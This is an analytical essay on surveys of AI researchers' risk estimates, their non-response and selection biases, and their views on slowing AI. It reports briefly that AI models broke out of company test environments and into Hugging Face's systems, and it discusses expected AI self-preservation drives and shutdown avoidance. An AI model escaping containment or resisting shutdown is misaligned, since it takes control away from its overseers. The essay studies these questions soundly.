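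AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate as normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A commenter on Grace's post replied that leading medical journals ask for more than 60%. The comparison with other surveys doesn't help much, since most large surveys of specialists may have the same problem.

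### The case that the bias is small

Katja Grace argued on the AI Impacts blog in October 2025 that the people who answered ESPAI hold much the same opinions as those who did not. Her first reason is that most invited researchers could not have known the survey would ask about extinction. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. A person who opened the questionnaire could look at three pages before having to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering.

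Thomas Dietterich declined the survey because of the questions' alarmed perspective, even though the invitation was vague. He told Scientific American that the perspective was the same "as in previous years", so he already knew the series. If 15% of the people who looked at the survey then left, about 490 people left. Suppose they all shared Dietterich's objection and would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. Adding them to the respondents would lower the share who gave it at least a 5% chance from 58% to 49%. Grace is right that the effect on most of the results is small, but it would be just enough to push the median below 5%.

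The invitation also named AI Impacts and some of the investigators, and linked to earlier rounds. Grace's evidence that this did not matter is that in 2022 she sent invitations under different logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and each combination of logos drew replies from 8–9% of people before the reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment. It also compared only how many people replied, and two logos could attract equally many people with quite different opinions. Comparing the risk estimates of people who saw different logos would be a better test.

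Payment is a stronger safeguard, because someone who answers for the money doesn't need an opinion about extinction to take part. AI Impacts offered $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which a paid group responded at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid one. But $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a senior engineer at Google, so payment can correct a skew in opinion while worsening a skew toward junior researchers. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face who ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer such emails, suspected that the respondents would be disproportionately junior.

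Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who responded to their survey and 589 who did not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. The figure was 61% for people in industry, 66% for women and 84% for people in Asia.

These imbalances seem to have had little effect on the risk estimates. Grace and colleagues report in the journal version that seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes, and respondents in industry and academia gave the same median. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave extinction a median of 10%, twice the figure for Europeans and North Americans, so including more of them would have raised the risk estimates. This check is limited because public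 profiles show people's employers and citations but not how they feel about surveys on extinction.

Grace also points out that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the last page, and that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even in her worst case, where the least worried 5% dropped out and another 5% skipped the extinction question, the median is still 5%, so skipped questions don't explain the result. She also argues that if people disliked the subject enough to avoid the survey, more of those who started would have stopped when they reached it. That is less convincing, because someone ten minutes into a paid questionnaire has a good reason to finish. The drop-out rate was also much higher in 2022, when 27% of respondents did not finish.

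People who were already very worried about AI cannot explain much of the result. Grace concedes that people who work on existential risk were probably keener than others to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines "a particular interest". Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, excluding them would lower the share of respondents who did so from 58% to 53%.

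Her best argument is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject had the same 5% median as the whole sample, so enthusiasts are very unlikely to have produced the figure.

It does not deal with people like Dietterich, who have thought about the subject and stay away from the survey because they think the risk is exaggerated. They would belong with the respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, whose median was 9%. That figure is more doubtful than the 5%, because worried people in this group had a reason to answer and dismissive people had a reason not to.

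Almost nothing is known about how many people refuse for such reasons. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why, and twelve of the tens of thousands invited did so. Two of the twelve wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI and attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. If a sixth of all non-respondents stayed away for reasons like these, none of them would have given 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the true share would be about 50%. But the twelve who explained themselves are a far more self-selected group than the survey's respondents.

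The data include answers from at least one critic of the questions, Tim van Erven. Grace's evidence makes a true share of 25% hard to believe, but it is weaker against a share of 45% or 50%, which is quite possible.

### A self-selected audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The organisers surveyed the audience before and after the event. One of the questions was the ESPAI question about extinction, to which AI researchers had given a median answer of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin, reports that the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk, with a mean of about 50%, and in the 60–80% range afterwards.

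Part of this tenfold difference comes from the question. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded", which removes one of the things that might prevent a catastrophe. They also offered seven ranges, with only one below 5% and 40–60% in the middle. A person with no clear opinion may well pick the middle. AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023, and few in the audience were AI researchers.

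A second question is easier to compare with earlier polls because it repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction word for word. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the sentence, compared with 70% of the American voters and about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates in the earlier polls. Opinion had probably shifted in two years, but it is unlikely to have shifted enough to explain the gap. Most people who attend a Wednesday evening talk about a book with that title already take the idea seriously.

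About 180 people attended, and 89 of them, nearly half, answered both questionnaires. That response rate is more than three times ESPAI's, but we can learn almost nothing from the results about what people at Harvard think, because the people who attended were already a selected group.

The study also shows a limit of Grace's best argument. In the Harvard audience, people who had heard little about AI risk gave much the same estimates before the talk as people who had heard a lot, so the sample would have looked unbiased by Grace's check. The check works for ESPAI only because people invited to take the survey did not know what it was mainly known for, whereas everyone in the Harvard audience had seen the title of the book. The comparison is rough because only 16 of the 89 were newcomers to the subject, but it makes the vague invitation more important to Grace's case than it first appears.

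Soares's talk changed newcomers' estimates the most. Nine of the fifteen people who had heard "a little" about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the true effect was smaller than the measured one.

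### Reaching the people who did not answer

The simplest remedy is to invite fewer people and try much harder to reach each one. If AI Impacts drew 400 authors at random and got 70% to answer, it would have 280 answers, a tenth as many as in 2023. Random error would be about plus or minus six percentage points. But if 57.8% again gave a probability of at least 5%, the worst-case range from non-response would shrink from 9–94% to 40–70%. The smaller survey would be more informative about the field as a whole, though not about small groups within it.

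A commenter on Grace's post suggested something like this, with a random sample of 4,000 and payments of $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The commenter found this hard to believe, and a real effect would be odd. Still, the result suggests that busy, well-paid people need more than money to respond, perhaps a phone call or a request from someone they know. Grace's 2025 post still lists much higher payments for some respondents as a way to estimate the remaining bias.

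Investigators can also ask a small random sample of the people who did not answer a single follow-up question, which measures q directly. If 45% of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, the true share would be 0.087 + 0.85 × 0.45, or 47%. The follow-up must reach most of the people it targets, so twelve replies to an optional link were not enough.

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, has tried to remove the main reasons for not answering. For *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), Vickers, Adamo and colleagues recruited an academic at each of 30 institutions in 12 countries to email the scientists there. The very short email linked to what they call a "10 second survey", with one statement and five possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In June 2023 they asked 20,085 scientists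 whether they agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19. Of these, 6,807 (33.9%) answered, and 93.2% of respondents agreed.

The researchers chose an easy statement to learn what a consensus looks like when measured this way. At four institutions, more than 55% of scientists answered. In February 2024, Vickers sent a survey in the same short format to 1,176 astrobiologists, and 44.6% answered. He sent all the emails himself this time, so the survey's brevity may affect the response rate more than whether the request comes from a colleague.

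Late respondents in their survey agreed less often than early ones, which may indicate how non-respondents would have answered. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 respondents and about 89% among the 2,302 who answered later. Agreement among the astrobiologists also fell, from 89.7% after two days to 86.5% at the end. If people who never answer resemble those who answer late, the true level of agreement about Covid-19 was perhaps 91%. AI Impacts sent several reminders in 2023 and could compare its early and late respondents in the same way without running a new survey.

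Vickers and colleagues accept that a response rate of a third leaves out most of the scientists asked, and that comparing respondents' age and gender with the population's cannot rule out a bias from, say, politics. Scientists might also reply less often as the surveys are repeated. Those at Argentina's national research council sent 165 answers to the first email in 2023 but only 143 to a second about six months later, although an out-of-date address list explains part of the fall. The philosopher James Ladyman complained to Coda Story that scientists "shouldn't be loaded up with societal duties no one else has", and scientists who agree may stop replying. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part between 2024 and 2027, so C-SCOPE, the centre that now runs the network, will see whether response rates fall.

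A ten-second survey would suit a question such as whether AI poses a serious risk of human extinction, though it could not collect the probabilities that ESPAI does. The bigger obstacle is that Vickers and colleagues left out scientists in industry, whose email addresses are usually not public. That hardly mattered for Covid-19, but in AI it would exclude most of the people who build the leading models. Industry researchers were also among the least likely to answer ESPAI.

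## Whether researchers want slower progress or stricter rules

Even a perfect measure of AI researchers' fears would not show whether they want AI development to slow down. A person can think a technology is dangerous and still expect a pause to fail or to have too many drawbacks. Investigators have to ask about restraint separately, and the answers depend heavily on how much restraint they ask about. Large majorities of researchers support more safety research and reject leaving AI unregulated. But in the surveys from 2023 to 2025, most did not favour slowing AI down or halting work on its most ambitious goal.

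### The question about pace

For ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They got these answers:

| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Slower progress was preferred by 34.7% of researchers and faster progress by 38.4%. A campaigner for a pause could truthfully report that 62% did not want AI to speed up, and an opponent could report that 65% did not want it to slow down. About 80% chose the current speed or one step slower or faster. More than three times as many chose "much faster" as chose "much slower", the option closest to a pause.

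The question included the instruction "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." This removes the objection that Kurzweil and More made to Joy, that careful developers would stop and careless ones would carry on. A researcher who would like every laboratory to work at half speed, but who expects an American pause to give China the lead, should answer "slower" in ESPAI and vote against an American pause. The 34.7% therefore probably overstates support for a pause by one country or a few willing companies. It is a better guide to support for the coordinated slowdown that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want to make possible.

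The same condition could also lower the figure. "All projects" might include software that reads medical scans as well as the largest language models. Someone who wanted to slow only frontier models had no option that fitted, and might have chosen "current speed".

"Current speed" also meant the speed in October 2023. AI has since advanced much faster than the respondents forecast, so some of the 26.9% who chose that answer would now have to choose "slower" to ask for the same pace. They might not, because their idea of a normal pace may have changed too.

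In the UCL survey of mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers how far they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Those who considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable were much more likely to agree than those who did not. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%). These comparisons between groups don't show that the same individuals held both views, but they do make it unsafe to assume that researchers who are very worried about AI want to slow it down.

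### More safety research

Researchers agree much more about funding safety research. In ESPAI, 70% of 1,329 respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does.

Many researchers who wanted more safety research did not want slower progress. Grace and colleagues assigned most questions at random, so the answers about safety research and the pace of progress describe roughly the same population. If 70% of it wanted more safety research and only 34.7% wanted slower progress, then at least 35% wanted the research but not slower progress. At least 8% must have wanted both more safety research and faster progress, since 38.4% wanted faster progress and the two groups add up to 108%.

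The definition of safety research was broad enough that people with very different fears could support it. It covered any work aimed mainly at "minimizing potential risks of AI systems", such as making models easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, and policy research on how the public could benefit most from AI. Some respondents saw a version that also mentioned bias, which made no detectable difference. The question did not specify what society should fund less in exchange.

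Support was weaker when Grace and colleagues asked about one specific problem, described by Stuart Russell: an advanced AI system will do exactly what people tell it to do, which may differ from what they want. Of the respondents, 54% considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. They may have thought it was too early, a less natural view now that models have broken out of companies' test environments.

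Asked how government funding for AI should change, the UCL respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less keen on military uses. When they named their biggest worry, only 1.6% of answers concerned the speed of development and 1.0% the possibility that progress would stall.

### Rules in general and rules now

Researchers also tend to support oversight, though the size of the majority varies with how soon a rule would apply and who would have to follow it.

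The highest figures come from a small group. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports what 51 experts thought of 50 practices for companies trying to build AGI, including risk assessments before release and audits by outsiders. On average, 85% agreed with a practice and under 5% disagreed. However, the practices were recommendations for companies, not laws with penalties. Agreeing was also easy, because respondents could approve of all 50 without choosing between them.

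The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It received answers from 475 people, two-thirds of them in academia and about a fifth students. Of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, 61% chose regulation as a key strategy for making AI safe, compared with 72% for technical research and 74% for education. Respondents could pick which topics to answer, and judging by the decimals in the published percentages, only about 160 people seem to have answered this part. They probably care more about safety than their colleagues do.

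The UCL survey is larger and covered more concrete obligations. Two-thirds of its respondents agreed that the creators of an AI system should be responsible for its real-world effects. More than 65% wanted to limit the text and images that companies use to train models, either by requiring permission or by letting people opt out. Requiring explicit permission from the creators of that material would be expensive for AI companies, yet 43% of researchers in industry supported it, nearly the same share as in universities (47%). This support is better evidence that researchers are willing to restrict companies than agreement with a general remark about regulation.

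But most UCL respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source. Open models would make a slowdown much harder to enforce, though respondents may have had good reasons for wanting them, such as weakening the hold of a few large companies. A researcher who wants strict liability, limits on training data and open models doesn't fit on either side of the debate over pausing AI development.

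The Pew Research Center published a comparison of 1,013 AI experts and the American public in April 2025. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation, so optimism about a technology is evidently compatible with support for rules. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute reported that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation, similar to the oversight of medicines.

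*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the timing of rules matters. In May 2024, the team surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 825 American adults, about AI systems that could perceive and feel, for example by experiencing pleasure or pain.

| Position on AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | Public |
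|---|---|---|
| Developers should introduce safeguards now | 68% agreed | 85% agreed |
| Governments should regulate immediately | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed | 66% agreed |
| Governments should never regulate | 78% disagreed | 70% disagreed |
| Governments should ban it | 66% disagreed | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed |
| Developers should never build it | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed |

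Nearly four-fifths of researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, but only two-fifths wanted regulation immediately. One could accurately report either that "78% of AI researchers reject a hands-off approach" or that researchers are evenly split on regulation.

Here too, more researchers expressed concern than favored restraint. Of the researchers, 46% agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 17% thought developers should never build it. Dreksler and colleagues showed each person a random half of the statements, so the two figures come from partly overlapping groups.

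These answers are only a rough guide to opinion about frontier AI. The median researcher put the chance that any such system existed in 2024 at 1%, so the ban would have applied to something most of them considered remote. Some may have rejected the ban because they doubted anyone could tell whether a system had feelings. The statement about safeguards was probably easier to accept because it did not specify which risks developers should guard against or who would be at risk.

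### Halting and prohibiting

Asked to choose, 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey gave priority to designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% to the direct pursuit of AGI. This result does not show support for a halt, though journalists and campaigners can easily read it that way. Hardly anyone would openly prefer an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. Respondents could also have chosen the first option because they thought AGI was a poor research goal, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it.

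AAAI also asked directly about halting research on AGI until such systems could be fully controlled. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), a notable minority supported this, and the majority either opposed a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one. People who object only that a halt is unenforceable might change their minds if governments had tools to monitor every large computing facility, though people who think it would sacrifice too much would still oppose it. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking for tools of that kind.

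*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey that asked when to build AGI, defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The survey invited 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. They could say that nobody should ever build AGI, that people should build it "Eventually, but not soon", that they should build it soon but not as fast as possible, or that they should develop more powerful systems as fast as possible. Field found little consensus within or between professional groups. The AI safety researchers, who were the most worried group, mostly chose "Eventually, but not soon" rather than never, though there were only about ten of them.

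Field's respondents agreed far more about whether to be concerned, with about 77% thinking that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, just as a doctor may believe that newspapers exaggerate the danger of a new virus and also that hospitals should prepare for it.

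People who wanted AGI soon agreed more strongly that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their average was 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 for people who never wanted AGI. This suggests that the disagreement about pace is partly technical, and evidence could in principle reduce that part. But people's preferences about pace may also shape their beliefs about whether AIs can be turned off.

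Almost all of these data come from before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before more than a thousand company employees asked for a way to slow down. In the newer survey that Sandle reported in 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Opinion may have shifted a good deal from ESPAI's 34.7%, but the difference may also reflect the newer survey's narrower subject, since ESPAI's question covered all AI progress. Only a survey that repeated ESPAI's question with a similar sample could separate the two explanations.

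### The rung that surveys skip

None of the surveys of researchers described above asked about the fourth rung, preparing the means to slow down. This is unfortunate because the company staff requested such preparation in July 2026, and because people who disagree about pausing might agree on it. The published answers are not enough to estimate support for it. Support could be near the 70% who wanted more safety research, since preparation commits nobody to stopping, or much lower if researchers suspect that governments would slow progress once they had the means.

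Investigators have long known how to ask about intermediate positions. Daniels's 1945 ballot of the Chicago scientists offered several options for using the atomic bomb. A yes-or-no question would have hidden the large group who wanted a demonstration first.

Support for an option can depend as much on what the alternatives are as on how many there are. The AI Policy Institute found that far fewer American voters would choose a ban when the alternative was mandatory standards than when it was no regulation. If researchers responded the same way, a survey that offered only a pause or business as usual would greatly overstate how many of them preferred a pause to every other option. AI Impacts could easily test this by offering such pairs of options to a random part of its next sample.

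### How much risk people will accept

Two researchers who give identical answers to ESPAI's risk questions, both putting the chance of catastrophe at 5%, may want opposite policies, because one would accept a 10% risk for AI's benefits and the other would accept no more than 1%.

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, not AI researchers, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these practitioners, 87% worked or had worked for the American government. They estimated the risk of a catastrophe from AI and stated what level of risk they considered acceptable. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

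This is closer to a judgement about policy than any probability of extinction is, but "at or above" includes people whose estimate exactly equalled their limit, who might find the risk barely acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues blur this distinction when they write elsewhere that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their threshold.

Low limits on acceptable risk seem to explain much of the 61%. Only one respondent in four gave a probability of 10% or more to a global catastrophe caused by AI before 2050. If respondents compared that estimate with their limits, more than a third of all respondents put the risk below 10% but still considered it at or past their limit. People can find a danger too high without expecting a disaster, just as most would refuse to board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing.

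A researcher who thinks a risk is higher than they would accept has reason to want it reduced, but not necessarily by slowing progress. The respondents leaned towards safety over speed and broadly supported guardrails, but they had little confidence that institutions could deliver them. Someone with these views might want a pause because institutions are weak, or might expect the same institutions to mishandle one.

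The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, supported the survey and was a partner in it. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that conducted it, says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The makeup of the sample is a more basic problem, because more than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy and so were hardly typical of security officials. A larger group recruited in the same way would have the same bias, though in the foreword the think tank's head and a retired general describe the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". The survey closed the day before Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, so alarm about that breach did not influence the answers.

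### What researchers think their colleagues think

Researchers who want restraint may keep quiet because they believe few colleagues agree with them. To find out whether they are right, investigators have to ask each person both what they think and what they expect others to think.

The best-known test of this in AI is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, conducted before the release of ChatGPT. It compares respondents' opinions with their guesses about how many colleagues would agree. Respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues held the loudest position in the field, that simply making models larger would solve real-world problems. They also underestimated how many valued linguistics and work with other disciplines.

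Respondents guessed each other's views on AGI much more accurately. They expected the subject to be controversial, and they were fairly evenly divided, with 58% agreeing that AGI should be an important concern for their field. Researchers do not always misjudge each other, so their wrong guesses about views on scaling are not enough to show that a hidden majority favors caution.

The wording of the question also affects these guesses. Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers to predict their own group's median forecast of when AI would have subjective experience. The researchers tended to guess too early a date, as if they overestimated how convinced their colleagues were. But when the question fixed the probabilities and asked for years, their guesses were accurate. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked only how much respondents thought their views differed from the typical AI researcher's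 on the arrival of machines that could outdo humans at every task. Of 671 respondents, 44% said not much, 46% a moderate amount and 10% a lot. These answers can't be checked as precisely as numerical guesses.

None of these surveys asked researchers to guess how many of their colleagues want AI to slow down. If the typical guess were 10% and the true share were 35%, publishing the true share might persuade more people to speak publicly, just as a long list of names could. If the typical guess were 60%, because the most famous signatories get so much attention, publishing the same figure would embarrass the campaign for a pause.

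## Which experts, and what they are in a position to know

In 2023 the median author at leading AI conferences put the chance of human extinction or something similar from AI at 5%. In February 2026, 59 leaders of work on AI safety and other existential risks answered a similar question, and their median was 25%. Campaigners can get a low or a high figure by choosing which group to call "the experts".

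Each kind of expert has an advantage that others lack. Conference authors know how current methods work, though many study subjects such as medical imaging and have never trained a large language model. Staff of frontier AI companies see models months before outsiders do, but their pay depends on those models. Academics are freer to criticise but often have to guess what happens inside the companies. Safety specialists have studied the arguments about catastrophe for years, usually because they found them convincing early on. The best forecasters have predicted world events accurately but may know little about AI.

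### How selection can produce an estimate of 25%

The 59 leaders had accepted invitations to a summit on existential risk. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 34%, and half of their answers lay between 14% and 50%. The question covered any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad.

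Much of the gap between 5% and 25% probably comes from who these people are. Someone who puts the risk near zero has little reason to spend a career on it. Imagine a field of 1,000 AI researchers, a few of whom go into safety work:

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Researchers | Number who go into safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 0 |
| 5% | 250 | 1 |
| 10% | 200 | 4 |
| 25% | 100 | 10 |
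| 60% | 50 | 10 |

The median in the whole field is 5% and the mean is 9%. Among the 25 who go into safety work, the median is 25% and the mean is 36%. These are close to the figures from the summit, although nobody in the example has learned anything or changed their mind.

The summit's organisers narrowed the sample further by choosing whom to invite and publishing only the answers of people who agreed to share them. One critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and complained that prominent people had circulated essays before the poll. The organiser who ran the survey accepted that the guests were chosen for an event about existential risk, but thought many had answered before reading the essays.

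The 25% answer could still be right. Geologists who specialise in earthquakes also chose a subject they thought important, and people rightly consult them about earthquakes. But earthquakes happen often enough for geologists to find out when they have exaggerated the risk, and safety researchers can't check their estimates of human extinction this way. Selection may also lower the estimates of other groups. A researcher who thinks AI has a 60% chance of killing everyone may refuse to build it, and would then stop publishing at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

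### Company researchers and academics

Interviews can show why groups disagree, which a table of probabilities can't. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

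Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many reasoned that faster research would bring every other danger sooner. Sixteen of the 25 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 expressed both the concern and the doubts. These views are compatible, because even if AI only doubled the speed of research, without explosive growth, regulators would have half as long to react to each advance.

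Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who mostly saw a fairly clear path from coding assistants to automated researchers. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance. (The academics were not unanimous, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.)

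The participants offered several explanations for the divide. A researcher who had left a frontier company said that people inside remember the old arguments against rapid progress, which "just turned out to be false". Others described a difference in culture, in which leaders of AI companies encourage staff to discuss these scenarios, while an academic who raises them risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some pointed out that believers leave universities to join the companies, and that companies have to impress investors.

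Outsiders should move towards the company researchers' view if their confidence comes from having seen better evidence, but discount it if it comes from who gets hired and who pays. Both effects are probably real. Anthropic's later figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of the company's research with light supervision. This supports the company researchers' view that automation was coming, but doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion follows.

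Opinion on red lines was split, and even supporters saw difficulties. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague limit is hard to enforce. A company researcher called verification "a nightmare", and others worried that governments would set the limit too early or too late. Sceptics often preferred to make companies report how far they had automated their research.

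Twenty out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole discipline. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. Of the 25 who took part, seven had published on closely related subjects, and ten came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the answers for some of the charts. The counts are also sometimes inconsistent. In one place, 17 of the 25 participants expect companies to keep their most capable research models to themselves, but in another, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer do.

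The interviews are least reliable when one person speaks for a whole country. A professor from China said that people there consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away. But in ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did. The two questions differ, and Asia is much larger than China, but the professor's impression would still be a poor basis for a claim about Chinese researchers.

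### What building AI qualifies a person to judge

An estimate of catastrophic risk combines several judgements, and machine learning is relevant to only some of them. Suppose that a catastrophe requires AI to become powerful enough to cause one, its developers to lose control of it, and everyone else to fail to stop it in time. If a researcher puts the first at 80%, the second at 20% given the first, and the third at 30% given both, the overall risk is

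0.80 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 4.8%,

which is close to the ESPAI median. Someone who trains models for a living is in a good position to judge the first two numbers. The third depends on governments, armies, electricity grids and hospitals. If it could be anything from 5% to 80%, the overall risk could be anything from 0.8% to 12.8%, even if the researcher is exactly right about the technology.

Judging other dangers requires specialists in other fields. A virologist knows better than a programmer whether instructions from a chatbot would help someone make a virus, and a historian of arms control may know more about whether rival countries would keep to an agreement. The physicists who advised on using the atomic bomb in 1945 made a recommendation about its use, even though they said they had no special competence in political and military problems.

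Grace and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, writing that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's course. That is a reason to consult other people too, but AI researchers' views still matter because somebody who doesn't understand how models learn will struggle with the first two numbers.

### Who has studied the arguments

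Many AI researchers have never worked on safety, and some safety advocates believe this explains why those researchers are not more worried. Field tested the idea in his 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by asking how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the safety terms. One of those terms was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown.

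Field takes the result to mean that many sceptics have not met the basic arguments, and recommends teaching the concepts first. But the result would look the same if people who already find the arguments persuasive go on to study them. A correlation between knowledge and belief can't show which explanation is right for AI safety. For example, people who know a lot of epidemiology tend to worry about pandemics, probably because of what they have learned, whereas people who know the vocabulary of astrology tend to believe in it, mostly because few others learn it.

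The way Field recruited people makes the first reading harder to establish. Most of the ten or so safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field himself belonged. The groups gave these average answers, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree":

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
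| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The groups disagreed a good deal about the off switch but hardly at all about self-preservation, which is the core of instrumental convergence. Overall, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge. Only 37% knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence", so at least one in seven accepted much of the idea without knowing its name. Familiarity with the vocabulary is a rather poor measure of whether someone has thought about the problem. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, which can't be right if 37% knew something about it.)

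Respondents didn't know all the machine-learning terms either. About two-fifths had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard statistical model. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine learning. A sceptic could therefore reverse Field's argument and say that safety researchers worry because they don't know enough about how AI works. The evidence for that is about as weak as the evidence for Field's argument, since both rely on the same kind of correlation from the same small sample.

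To tell the two readings apart, investigators would have to teach the arguments to people who had not chosen to study them, and measure their opinions before and after. Soares's talk at Harvard raised many newcomers' estimates, but they had chosen to attend and heard one side for one evening. A better experiment would randomly assign AI researchers to a course that included the best replies from sceptics, and ask for their opinions again a year later.

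### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the people most certain about a technology are those one step away from it, who use or promote it without doing the underlying work. Its builders, who are often assumed to trust it most, tend to be fairly uncertain because they know how the results were produced and what might be wrong with them. Uncertainty is highest among people who are distant from the technology or opposed to it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the confident middle group forms the trough.

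MacKenzie had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles. The engineers who worked on accuracy had doubts about it, but officials who relied on the missiles did not share them. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, had much greater doubts. He supported spending on bombers, the missiles' main rival, and argued that nobody had tested the missiles properly.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie's prediction at the start of their paper and claim to have found this pattern in AI. They conclude from the UCL survey that "distance lends enchantment" and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. Their results don't establish this, because finding a trough requires measuring each person's certainty and surveying people at several distances from the technology. The UCL team reports no direct measure of certainty, and about 95% of its respondents had jobs that mostly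 or somewhat involved AI.

The survey shows that researchers worry about many different things, but each of them could still be certain of their own view. If half of a group is sure that AI is safe and the other half is sure that it is dangerous, the group is divided but nobody in it is uncertain. The closest measure of uncertainty is the share who answered "don't know" to a question about training data, which was 5% among researchers and 25% in a British poll of the public. That fits the far side of MacKenzie's graph, where outsiders are unsure, but doesn't show whether there is a trough in between.

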